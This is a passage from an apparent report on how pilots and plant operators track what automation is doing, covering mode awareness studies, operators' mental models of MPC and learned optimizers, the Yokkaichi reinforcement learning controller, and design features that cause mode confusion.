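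Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without engaging a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. A plant operator might similarly enter a new limit for steam without realizing that the optimizer's control of steam is off.

These numbers are not failure rates for ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods used volunteer pilots and designed the flight around weaknesses they had found in their earlier surveys and training observations. But the hardest points involved rare situations with little time to think, when a wrong belief about the automation does the most damage.

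The method needs some changes for a learned optimizer. The flight management system follows written rules, so Sarter and Woods could mark each answer right or wrong. To mark a prediction about a trained policy, an experimenter would have to run the policy under the same engagement pattern, many times if the policy acts partly at random. Plant operators also often have time to look up the status, while a pilot aborting a takeoff has seconds to act. But operators can't look up which way steam will go unless the display includes a prediction.

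### How often pilots look at the mode

Eye trackers can record whether pilots look at the mode display. In a study by Björklund and colleagues (2006), which Sarter summarizes, 12 professional pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight. The automation changed mode 418 times, 247 times because of a pilot's action and 171 times by itself. Pilots looked at the mode display within 10 seconds of 47 percent of the changes, looked between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 percent, and never visually checked the remaining 40 percent or so. The pilot flying checked 56 percent and the other pilot 65 percent. Pilots were not significantly more likely to check changes the automation made by itself than changes a pilot caused.

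According to Rosenkrans, Boeing's research similarly indicated that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes went undetected, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one.

Overall viewing time is harder to interpret. In two of the studies that Sarter reviews, pilots spent only 2.5 and 4.7 percent of their viewing time on the mode display, but the display consists of a few short labels. In the 2.5 percent study, an average glance at it lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the instruments around it. A third study found that the pilot flying looked at the labels about once every 9.5 seconds and the other pilot about once every 4.1 seconds. A brief, well-timed glance may be all a pilot needs, so the unchecked changes in the Amsterdam study are better evidence of a problem than a low percentage of viewing time.

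A pilot's mode labels appear together on a screen directly ahead. An operator supervising 30 MVs has 30 statuses and 60 limits, probably spread over several screens with hundreds of other values. Operators would probably miss at least as many changes as pilots do, except those that trigger an alarm, but this is a guess based on the layout.

### What each measure misses

Diez and colleagues used freeze-and-ask probes, in which the experimenter stops the simulation, often hides the screens, and asks about the current state. In a plant simulator, the question might be which variables are on and which are stuck at a limit. Because the answers come from memory, the method may underrate an operator who remembers little but always checks the right screen before acting, as Andre and Degani recommend. The questions can also change behaviour. Mumaw and Billman warn that artificial tasks give people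 a reason to monitor for the sake of the test. Asking after the run avoids the interruption but relies even more on memory.

Prediction questions come closest to measuring whether someone knows what the automation will do. But people may know the answer and not use it under pressure, as the aborted takeoff showed. A question can also remind people of something they had forgotten. When Sarter and Woods asked pilots directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realized they had forgotten it. And someone with a wrong model of the automation can still get a single question right by luck. For the heater, the experimenter should ask about steam both when waste heat is off and when feed is off, because someone who believes that steam makes up for everything will be right only in the first case.

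Asking people how well they understand the automation is no substitute for measuring their mode awareness. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had suggested. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Gaze data show where the eyes pointed, and Mumaw and Billman list several ways in which this differs from awareness. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio, look straight at a value without seeing that it is wrong, or notice a movement in peripheral vision. A pilot may also read a mode label without understanding it. In the study that found 2.5 percent viewing time, 20 experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. At one point the automation entered a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its planned descent. Four pilots made sure they had the right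 mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and many of those who missed the descent were surprised. An analysis based on gaze alone would have counted those nine as aware.

In the same experiment, the researchers displayed false mode labels without changing the aircraft's behaviour. Mumaw's outline of the study includes two false labels for pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, and one for the autothrottle. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the mode display, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the label was inappropriate. The aircraft was flying normally, so a pilot who was watching altitude and speed had no other sign of trouble.

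In an earlier simulator experiment, the researchers changed the vertical mode itself. Rosenkrans reports that 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path, even though the display announced each change normally. This is stronger evidence because the missed changes had consequences, but it doesn't show whether the pilots overlooked the new mode or saw it and misunderstood it. Planted changes are also hard to repeat, since participants who notice one will probably look for more.

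Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the gold standard for measuring awareness, because it usually requires the person to have noticed and understood. They still recommend checking noticing and understanding separately, and the case of the pilot who disconnected the autothrottle without knowing why supports this. For a partly enabled optimizer, a reasonable test would be to switch a variable off unannounced in a simulator, record whether the operator looks and acts, and then ask the operator what the optimizer will do next.

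### Operators supervising MPC

*A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) presents a testbed, built at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that could run such an experiment. It simulates two reactors and a separator that make a product, B, from a raw material, A. Both the reaction that makes B and the one that turns B into an unwanted by-product give off heat, and high temperatures favour the by-product. The process has nine measurements and nine valves. An MPC controls the composition of the product by sending temperature setpoints to simpler controllers, which adjust heating and cooling to reach them.

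The participant sees one screen like a normal DCS display and another with a table of the MPC's actions. The software logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and the designers allowed for eye trackers and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. They also built in disturbances and failures. This matters because, as Ranjan and Kaisare point out, an MPC's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure, and the operator has to tell these from moves that are merely unexpected. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier environment that also lets researchers study operators working with MPC.

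Later work from IIT Madras has not yet filled the gap. In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) calculated how much each input contributed to an MPC's move on a simulated reactor with a single MV. They conclude that the explanations match operators' understanding of cause and effect in the process, but they report no test with operators. Partial engagement was also impossible with only one MV.

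The same three researchers did test people in *Analysis of Decision Support System for Control Room Operators Using Cognitive Measures* (2024). Participants looked for the causes of faults in a simulated chemical plant, with and without a cause-and-effect map on the screen. The researchers compared the order in which people looked at parts of the screen with the links on the map, to infer changes in their mental models. This is a promising way to study whether people understand how variables affect each other, but a map may guide the eyes along its links whether or not the viewer understands them. The experiment also did not involve an MPC. No published study appears to have measured how well operators on the IIT Madras testbed know what its MPC is doing.

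No published controlled study appears to have examined operators supervising a learned optimizer that is enabled for only some variables, either. The closest experiments don't include partial control. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and one group had help from a system trained by reinforcement learning. The system recommended an exact value for a controller, which the participant then entered by hand. Because participants always controlled every variable, the study couldn't test whether they could keep track of which variables an optimizer controlled.

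*Shadow operator* (2023) gave more control to the machine, an MPC that adjusts an air separation plant when its production rate changes. The researchers had the MPC make wrong decisions in three tasks, and two operators had to notice and take over. The operator who had trained with the MPC took over earlier and scored higher than the one who had not. With only one person in each condition, the difference could come from the operators themselves rather than the training. Taking over also meant controlling every variable, so neither operator had to work out what the MPC would do with the rest.

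## How operators learn what the optimizer will do

Operators form their mental model of an optimizer from training, watching its moves, colleagues' rules of thumb and their own small experiments. These sources mostly cover the optimizer's usual state, with nearly every variable on and few at a limit. The model therefore tends to be accurate in ordinary operation and least reliable for combinations of active variables that operators rarely use.

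### Where the beliefs come from

Training courses tend to teach procedures first. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews converting to the Boeing 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots quickly learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many did not understand how the parts of the flight management system worked together. They did not necessarily learn this with later experience. Pilots could work around features they didn't understand, so they had little reason to study them, and some features were unsafe to try in flight.

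An operator's mistakes may also go uncorrected. Krebsbach and Musliner describe written procedures that give instructions without reasons, and operators whose mental models are much coarser than those of the procedure writers. If a procedure says to close a valve gradually over half an hour, an operator may close it in two large steps a few minutes apart, because the valve ends up closed either way. The plant then takes hours to settle, and the operator may never connect the upset with the shortcut. One trainer had recorded mistakes like this but would not discuss them with the operators for fear of offending them.

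Operators also learn by watching the optimizer, though a single move is hard to interpret. If reflux rises on a distillation column, the optimizer may be responding to the top temperature, to a change in feed, or to steam that has just reached its limit. A colleague might offer a shortcut, such as "when it cuts the feed, look for a steam valve that's fully open". A rule like this could save a new operator months of watching, but colleagues often leave out the conditions under which it holds.

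An operator can test a belief about the optimizer by changing one limit slightly and seeing which variables move. This gives better evidence than watching alone because the operator chose the change and knows when it happened. But a column can take hours to settle, the feed may change in the meantime, and few operators would try unusual settings on a running plant out of curiosity. A simulator avoids these problems if it runs the same version of the optimizer as the plant.

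In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested how well 202 airline pilots could explain events in which correctly working automation did something unexpected. The pilots said they had learned most of what they knew about the automation from airline training, airline materials and their own experience. In the event that was easiest to explain, an aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and flew straight through it. For this event, 83 percent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, probably because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot for the same reasons. Only 29 and 21 percent did so for two events that depended on calculations inside the flight management computer.

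Pilots with more experience of flying or of automation did not do significantly better, and the source of their training made no significant difference. Some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot currently flew, which could have lowered the scores. Still, the pattern suggests operators will most easily understand moves they would have made themselves.

Experience helps operators with the situations they have encountered. In Sarter and Woods's simulated flight, five of the six trainees could not describe how to program an intermediate descent, while all 14 experienced pilots could. But five of the experienced pilots did not know what the automation does in a rarer situation, when a pilot demands too steep a climb.

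### How rare conditions drop out

In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) proposes that people forget exceptions to a rule when they rarely encounter them. On the Boeing 737, pressing the altitude hold button makes the autopilot hold the current altitude, unless the aircraft is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots use the button several times in a normal flight but almost never on the glideslope, so they forget the exception and remember only that pressing the button levels the aircraft off. If air traffic control asks for a level-off during the final approach, the pilot may press the button repeatedly with no effect.

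If a rule rarely applies, pilots may forget it or never learn it. If they use a rule every day but one of its conditions is almost always true, they remember the rule but forget the condition. Javaux calls this frequential simplification.

People also extend a rule to cases that resemble the ones they know, which Javaux calls inferential simplification. In several of the 737's climb modes, the autopilot switches to a levelling-off mode as the aircraft nears its target altitude. Some pilots assume that it always does this in go-around mode too, which flies the climb after an abandoned landing. With both autopilot channels engaged, it switches only if the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the tail's trim setting is suitable. If either condition isn't met, the aircraft climbs through its target. Both usually are met, so pilots seldom discover their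 mistake.

Javaux worked out 44 rules for four of the 737's modes and reported that the account, together with the effects of multi-step procedures and poor displays, explained most if not all of the known difficulties. It also predicted several previously unreported gaps in pilots' knowledge, which instructors at the airline Sabena then confirmed. But Javaux called these results preliminary. The frequencies came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew normal flights, so instructors supplied both the inputs and the confirmation. *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002) later presented the approach as a general method. An optimizer's engagement patterns form a finite set of states, but its possible moves within each pattern do not.

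Operators would see some patterns far more often than others. Suppose they leave each of eight MVs on 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All eight are then on for $0.95^8$, or 66 percent, of the time, and exactly one is off for 28 percent. The other 247 patterns share the remaining 6 percent. Any particular pair is off, with the other six on, for 0.18 percent of the time, or about four hours in a working year of 2,160 hours. Real operators often switch variables off in groups, as when they take equipment out of service, so they would see a few of the rare patterns more often than in this example and most of them less often.

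On the column, operators could come to overlook the condition "steam is on", meaning that the optimizer controls the steam. Suppose the optimizer normally controls both reflux and steam. When the top product becomes impure, it raises reflux and adjusts steam to protect the bottom product. On Rosenthal's column, these steam adjustments cancel most of the effect of reflux, so the operator gets used to large reflux moves. Then a colleague takes back control of the steam and holds it constant. The optimizer now correctly makes only a tiny reflux move, and the operator may think it has stopped working.

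Inferential simplification could do as much harm. An operator who has taken back three MVs without any visible effect may conclude that taking back an MV is always harmless, but the optimizer may have been using the fourth to hold a CV at its limit.

### The paper dryer

A lost condition can also make a correct move look like an error. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam-heated cylinders dry the wet sheet. The two MVs are the steam pressures in dryer sections 4 and 5. The two CVs are the paper's moisture at the size press, partway along the machine, and at the reel, where the machine winds up the finished sheet.

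Forbes and colleagues compare MPC with two single control loops. One loop uses the section 4 pressure to control moisture at the size press, and the other uses the section 5 pressure to control moisture at the reel. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. The first loop returns the size press moisture to its target, but the section 5 pressure reaches its upper limit, so the reel moisture stays off target. MPC instead lets the size press moisture drop below its target, because this brings the reel moisture closer to its target.

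Some invented numbers show why. Suppose wetter paper raises both moistures by 2 points. Let $p_4$ and $p_5$ be the increases in the two pressures, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the remaining errors at the size press and the reel:

$$e_1 = 2 - p_4, \qquad e_2 = 2 - 0.5\,p_4 - p_5, \qquad p_5 \le 0.5$$

Extra steam in section 4 dries the paper before the size press, and some of that effect lasts until the reel. The single loops raise $p_4$ by 2, which puts the size press on target. Reaching the target at the reel would then take $p_5 = 1$, but $p_5$ is only 0.5, so the paper there stays 0.5 points too wet.

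If the MPC minimizes $e_1^2 + e_2^2$, it also raises $p_5$ to its limit but sets $p_4$ to 2.2. The size press is then 0.2 points too dry and the reel 0.4 points too wet. If the engineers care more about the reel and give its squared error four times the weight, $p_4$ rises to 2.5. The size press is then 0.5 points too dry and the reel is 0.25 points too wet.

An operator used to single loops sees a section 4 pressure that is too high and paper that is too dry at the size press, as if the controller had overshot. If the operator took back control of the pressure and reduced it to 2, the size press would return to its target and the problem would seem fixed. The reel would go back to being 0.5 points too wet, but the operator already knew it was off target and might not notice that it had become worse. The intervention would therefore strengthen the operator's mistaken belief that the controller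 had overshot.

With no limit on $p_5$, the loops and the MPC would settle at the same pressures, $p_4 = 2$ and $p_5 = 1$, with both moistures on target. An operator who thinks of the MPC as two separate loops therefore predicts the final result correctly as long as section 5's pressure is below its limit. If it usually is, the operator has little chance to learn that the MPC works differently.

Forbes and colleagues believe that some operators would understand the trade-off immediately and many would not, though they did not test this. They recommend discussing simple examples of unexpected but correct moves with operators. A learned optimizer might make a similar trade-off, but it would be harder to explain. An engineer can explain an MPC's trade-off by pointing to the weights in its objective function. The reward used to train a learned policy may contain similar weights, but training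 doesn't guarantee that the policy makes exactly the trade-off they imply.

### Fooling a controller

Sometimes the controller takes the wrong action, and the operator has to predict it. In the cracker incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, the unit had lost half its combustion air, and the temperature loop was about to make things worse by adding catalyst. The official remedy, which they call "the Foolie", is to enter a false temperature setpoint.

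Only a person who understood both the plant and the loop would see the need for the trick. Someone who understood only the plant might not expect the loop to open the catalyst valve, while someone who understood only the loop would expect this but see nothing wrong with it.

Krebsbach and Musliner see this as an example of a general problem. Simple controllers depend on assumptions they aren't programmed to check, in this case a constant air supply, and operators have to notice when an assumption fails. A learned policy has the same weakness if its training always included a full air supply.

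Entering a false setpoint works less well with an optimizer than with a PID loop. With a PID loop, the operator can work out what the false setpoint will do because only one valve responds. An MPC might use every available MV to reach the false target, including some the operator hadn't considered. A learned policy may never have been trained on such a setpoint, so even its designers could find its response hard to predict. Taking the catalyst valve away from the optimizer would usually be safer than entering a false setpoint, provided the operator also knows how the remaining variables will respond.

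### What a learned policy adds

Most industrial MPC software uses linear models. Away from the limits, twice the disturbance produces roughly twice the response, so an operator can extrapolate from small moves to large ones. If a process is too nonlinear for one model, engineers can use a separate model for each operating region. According to Forbes and colleagues, paper makers may group their grades by weight and switch models when the machine changes between groups. MPC's behaviour also changes when a variable reaches a limit, as in the dryer, but engineers can calculate the new response from the same grid of gains.

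A learned policy can respond differently at every operating point, and operators have no list of regions to consult. It may barely react to a falling temperature until the temperature crosses some threshold, and then react strongly. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) studied a learned controller for an industrial compressed air system by feeding it carefully chosen states and recording its outputs. This can reveal the thresholds at which the policy switches a compressor. An operator who had seen the system on only one side of a threshold would have no reason to expect the switch.

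*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) describes how to approximate a learned policy with many linear ones, each valid in its own region of the plant's states. The weights in each region show how much each measurement affects the output. The operator must learn a table of gains for every region, rather than the single table for an MPC, and must also know which region the plant is in.

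### After retraining

When engineers retrain a policy because the plant has changed or because they want better performance, what operators learned about the old policy may be wrong for the new one. Engineers also update the models in MPC, but they can compare the old and new grids entry by entry and tell operators which responses have changed. Operators would learn very little from a comparison of two neural networks' weights.

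Even policies trained on identical data can behave differently. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) repeatedly trained policies for a low-cost robot arm, changing only the random numbers used in training. Two versions of one policy usually missed the ball with their first grasp. One then recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 attempts, and the other in 2 of 20. These are small samples from a very different machine, but the versions differed most in how they recovered after a mistake, when a plant operator most needs to know what the automation will do.

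Two policies can also behave identically in tests for different reasons. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions but relied on different features of their inputs. A combination of several such policies was more robust to changed conditions than a single policy, which implies that the individual policies then stopped agreeing. Even if a retrained optimizer passes the same acceptance test as its predecessor, operators can't assume that it will behave the same way in an engagement pattern the test didn't cover.

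Improving the optimizer's policy can even make the plant run worse for a while. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to sort objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI. The workers learned when the AI tended to be wrong. An update then made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases it used to get right. The team performed worse because workers relied on advice they should have rejected. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learned the AI's weaknesses more easily when these depended on fewer conditions and did not vary at random, which fits Javaux's account.

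Users may not notice that they need to relearn a system after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system even when an update had made it worse. Airline pilots have had a milder version of this problem. Sarter and Woods surveyed 135 pilots at an airline that was using three slightly different versions of its flight management software. The pilots gave 54 reports of the system rejecting their input because the required format differed between versions, and in some cases this contributed to the aircraft violating an altitude restriction. The flight system at least displayed an error message, whereas a retrained optimizer would make a different move without one.

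### Is a good approximation enough?

Operators arguably never have a complete model of anything they control. They run PID loops without calculating integrals, and experienced operators supervise MPC without inverting matrices. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argues that a mental model should leave out details the operator doesn't need. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017), in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, formalize this idea as the "full-control" mental model, which contains only the information a person needs to control a system completely and avoid surprises.

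Being right about the optimizer most of the time isn't good enough, although the reply is correct that operators can ignore most of the detail. In the earlier calculation with eight MVs, an operator who understood the optimizer with everything on and with any one variable off would be prepared 94 percent of the time. The other 6 percent is more than 120 hours in a working year. Those hours would probably include many of the difficult ones, because operators tend to take variables back when equipment fails or the plant is upset.

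Mauro and colleagues suggest a more useful standard: for each mode, pilots should know what the automation controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches a target or fails to. They don't need to know the engineering behind it. For a partly enabled optimizer, operators should also know which variables it will move in place of a missing one, and in which direction. They often don't need to know exactly how far.

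Rushby shows how to test whether an operator's simplified mental model is good enough. The method represents both the automation and a plausible mental model as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches every possible sequence of events for one after which the two no longer match. For a simplified autopilot, the program found a mismatch in a quarter of a second. After several changes to the autopilot's rules, the same mental model was adequate. The remedy for an operator's oversimplified model may therefore be to change the automation rather than to provide more training.

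Rushby also proposes taking the model in the training material, removing the parts that people will forget according to Javaux, and testing what remains. Another proposal is to test a mental model of one aircraft against a different aircraft, which would work equally well for the old and new versions of an optimizer. This method suits the on/off patterns but not the plant's temperatures and flows, which are continuous, so nobody can check every value. For those, engineers could reduce the optimizer's moves to up, down or unchanged and run many simulated cases in each pattern. This would find some mismatches between the mental model and the optimizer but could not rule out others.

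Trainers could then concentrate on the cases where the simplified model fails. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes research on teaching people a learned policy through demonstrations of increasing difficulty. Learners take tests along the way and get more demonstrations and tests after wrong answers. In a plant simulator, an operator could switch off a variable that is usually available, predict the optimizer's next steam move, see the actual move, and try again. This would give operators the corrections that Krebsbach and Musliner found missing.

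### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The longest published experience with a learned controller in a chemical plant comes from ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. The plant had failed to automate the job with either PID loops or its advanced control system.

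In August 2020 JSR, which then owned the plant, began a joint project with the automation company Yokogawa. Engineers built a simulator of the process and trained a reinforcement learning controller on it. They then compared the controller's choices with past operating data and, as Yokogawa (2022) reports, asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy savings unclear, they went back to training it.

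For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. If recommendations came as often as the operators' earlier adjustments, all the shifts together would have reviewed about 17,000. This was a good opportunity to learn, because operators had to consider each move before it happened. But the weather affects this column, and six months can't include every season.

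From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller moved the valves itself for 35 days. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, fixed rules limited what the controller could do, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, so six months of reviewing recommendations had evidently not made all of its moves familiar.

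The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. The accounts differ on whether operators had to get used to a new version. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, while Yokogawa's customer story says a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022. The staff also said they were building another model and could return to the current one if it didn't work.

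Yokogawa produced or supported all of these accounts, including the 2026 article, which it sponsored. They are good evidence that a learned controller can run two difficult valves for years, but much weaker evidence about the operators' mental models. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the long review "helped operators understand and trust the model", and the staff said people could gain know-how by watching the controller's unusual moves. Nobody published a measurement of that understanding. Operators who now feel comfortable may have learned to predict the controller or just got used to leaving it alone.

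The review period would have been an ideal time to test whether operators were learning to predict the optimizer. They could have written down the valve settings they expected before seeing each recommendation. If their predictions had become more accurate over the six months, that would have been direct evidence of learning, and the engineers could have used the remaining errors to decide which moves to explain.

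The case also provides little evidence about partial engagement. AI control can be on or off for each of the two valves, which allows four combinations, but the accounts describe operators stopping the AI altogether, not taking back one valve and leaving the other under AI control. An operator who has watched the AI move both valves for four years has little basis for predicting how it would move one with the other fixed.

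## Automation surprises and their causes in design

Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI because its moves made them nervous, although nothing in the plant had failed and the controller was working as intended. In an automation surprise, the automation does something its supervisor did not expect or fails to do something the supervisor expected. Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

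Automation that fails to act can be as dangerous as automation that acts unexpectedly. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The pilots had probably not recognized that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode.

### Neither a breakdown nor a slip

After an automation surprise, there is often nothing to repair, as there would be with a stuck valve. Woods and Sarter report that designers tend to respond to such events by saying that the system "performed as designed", which is usually true but doesn't help the next crew avoid the same surprise.

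A slip of the hand is different because the person does something they did not mean to do, but it can lead to a surprise. In an incident FlightGlobal describes, the pilot flying an Embraer E190 accidentally switched the autopilot from flight level change mode to flight path angle mode. The captain was watching the terrain outside and did not notice. The aircraft descended more steeply, at over 3,000 feet per minute, even as the pilot flying tried to select a higher altitude. The crew disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. A better-placed switch might have prevented the slip, but after it happened the crew needed a way to see that the altitude selector no longer did what they expected.

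In a mode error, someone does what would have been right in a different mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* argues that these errors require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

In the control room, it can be hard to tell an automation surprise from a failure. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from its displays, and sometimes too late to recover. An operator who sees steam falling for no obvious reason faces the same problem. With MPC, an engineer can determine afterwards which it was by solving the optimization problem again. A learned policy may have no independent statement of the right move to check against, in which case "performed as designed" means little more than that the software ran.

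Surprises are common even among professionals. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots. Of those who responded, 61 percent said some things about the automation still took them by surprise, and 73 percent had inadvertently selected a wrong mode.

### Six features that cause confusion

In 1997 the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later study by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues from Leveson's laboratory, gives these as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on operator authority and unintended side effects. The list draws on research into pilots' difficulties with automation.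 Designers can use it to look for potential problems, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributes. The aviation cases below come from the sources, while the plant examples are invented.

An interface is ambiguous if the same entry or reading means different things in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots probably confused two descent modes, according to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004). They wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots set both the angle and the descent rate with the same knob, according to the training page *Mental Model*.

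Suppose an operator's screen has one box for steam flow. The number in the box is an upper limit when the optimizer controls steam and the setpoint when it doesn't. Steam is at 30 tonnes an hour, and the operator types 40 to give the optimizer more room. If a colleague has already taken steam off optimizer control, the flow controller will raise the flow to 40.

Automation behaves inconsistently when it responds differently to similar situations. On the MD-80 airliner, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude in flight level change mode but not in vertical speed mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) attributes this to the engineers' reasoning that vertical speed mode commands a constant rate of climb or descent and so has no altitude target. That is logical, but a pilot who has just dialled in an altitude may still expect the autopilot to level off there.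 Even flight level change mode gave no protection for later altitude restrictions on the approach, according to a Boeing 757 captain whose report the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reprints.

A partly enabled optimizer could have the same fault. Suppose an operator uses the optimizer's screen to limit steam flow to 40 tonnes an hour. Later someone takes steam flow out of the optimizer's control, and a temperature controller starts supplying the setpoint. Because the limit exists only inside the optimizer, the temperature controller can raise the flow above 40 tonnes an hour.

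An indirect mode change is one the operator did not command. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an example in a flight system they largely invented, based on the MD-11's documentation. The aircraft is descending along a planned path toward an altitude where a speed limit begins. If it is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the system levels it off until its speed is three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent.

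Shedding is the obvious equivalent in a plant, but an automatic return can be just as confusing. If the optimizer drops steam when the flow meter becomes erratic and takes it back ten minutes after the readings settle, an operator who has been adjusting steam by hand will find the setpoint moving. Joshi and colleagues point out that designers can't remove all indirect mode changes without losing the benefits of automation. Designers can still make those changes visible to operators.

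Rodriguez and colleagues' example also lacks feedback. When the aircraft levels off, the main mode display does not change, and the pilot sees only a speed message on another screen. Joshi and colleagues call a mode a "hidden mode" if it changes how the system responds without any indication to the operator. In their flight guidance system, whether pressing one switch turns off the mode labels depends partly on a setting that appears only on the other pilot's display, though they doubt this case matters much.

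A hidden mode could matter more in the heater example, where the optimizer adds 5 units of waste heat and cuts steam by 1 because steam costs three times as much. Suppose an engineer lowers the steam price from 3 to 0.5 on a screen that operators never see. The best plan then reverses both moves, raising steam by 5 and cutting waste heat by 1, although every switch, limit and measurement on the operator's screen is unchanged.

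Limits on operator authority keep people from putting a system into a dangerous state. Joshi and colleagues warn that such limits can also block an action needed in an emergency, and that crews may not know when a limit applies. A crew may also rely on a limit that isn't there, especially if most modes have it. An Airbus A330 that crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994 had a similar gap, although the missing protection was part of the automation's own control. During a simulated engine failure, the aircraft unexpectedly entered altitude acquisition mode. Butler, Miller and colleagues report in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* that this was the only mode without pitch protection, which limits the angle of the nose.

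Systems also ignore commands that do not apply in the current mode. An A320 captain reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that the crew had pressed a button to begin a managed descent, which does not work while the aircraft is flying on a heading. The aircraft stayed at 35,000 feet for four minutes, until air traffic control asked whether it was descending. In a plant, engineers might prevent operators from setting the upper limit on steam flow below 34. If an operator types 30 and the screen accepts it while the optimizer keeps using 34, the operator will think the steam flow is safer than it is.

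An unintended side effect is something a command does in addition to what the operator wanted. Bredereke and Lankenau describe an MD-88 whose captain had set the autopilot to capture an altitude of 5,000 feet during a climb. An adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed the capture, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that altitude. Some side effects are useful, as when selecting a function also switches on the system it needs. Joshi and colleagues note that people can even be confused when a side effect they expected does not occur.

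Suppose that when an operator takes steam back from the optimizer, the system also removes a distillation column's bottom temperature from the optimizer's list of controlled variables (CVs), and that returning steam does not restore the temperature to the list. After steam is returned, its indicator is green again, so the operator assumes that everything is back to normal. But the optimizer can now save steam while nothing controls the bottom temperature.

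Several of these cases fit more than one category. In the MD-88 case, for example, the side effect was also an indirect mode change, and the pilot had too little feedback to notice it. The list works better as a set of questions for a design review than as a way to sort accidents. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues later adapted the hazard analysis method STPA to the same problem.

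### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The aircraft was a Boeing 777, in which the autopilot controls the flight path by moving the control surfaces, and a separate system, the autothrottle, controls engine power by moving the thrust levers. Pilots can fly by hand and leave the autothrottle on, much as a plant operator can take back one variable and leave another to an optimizer.

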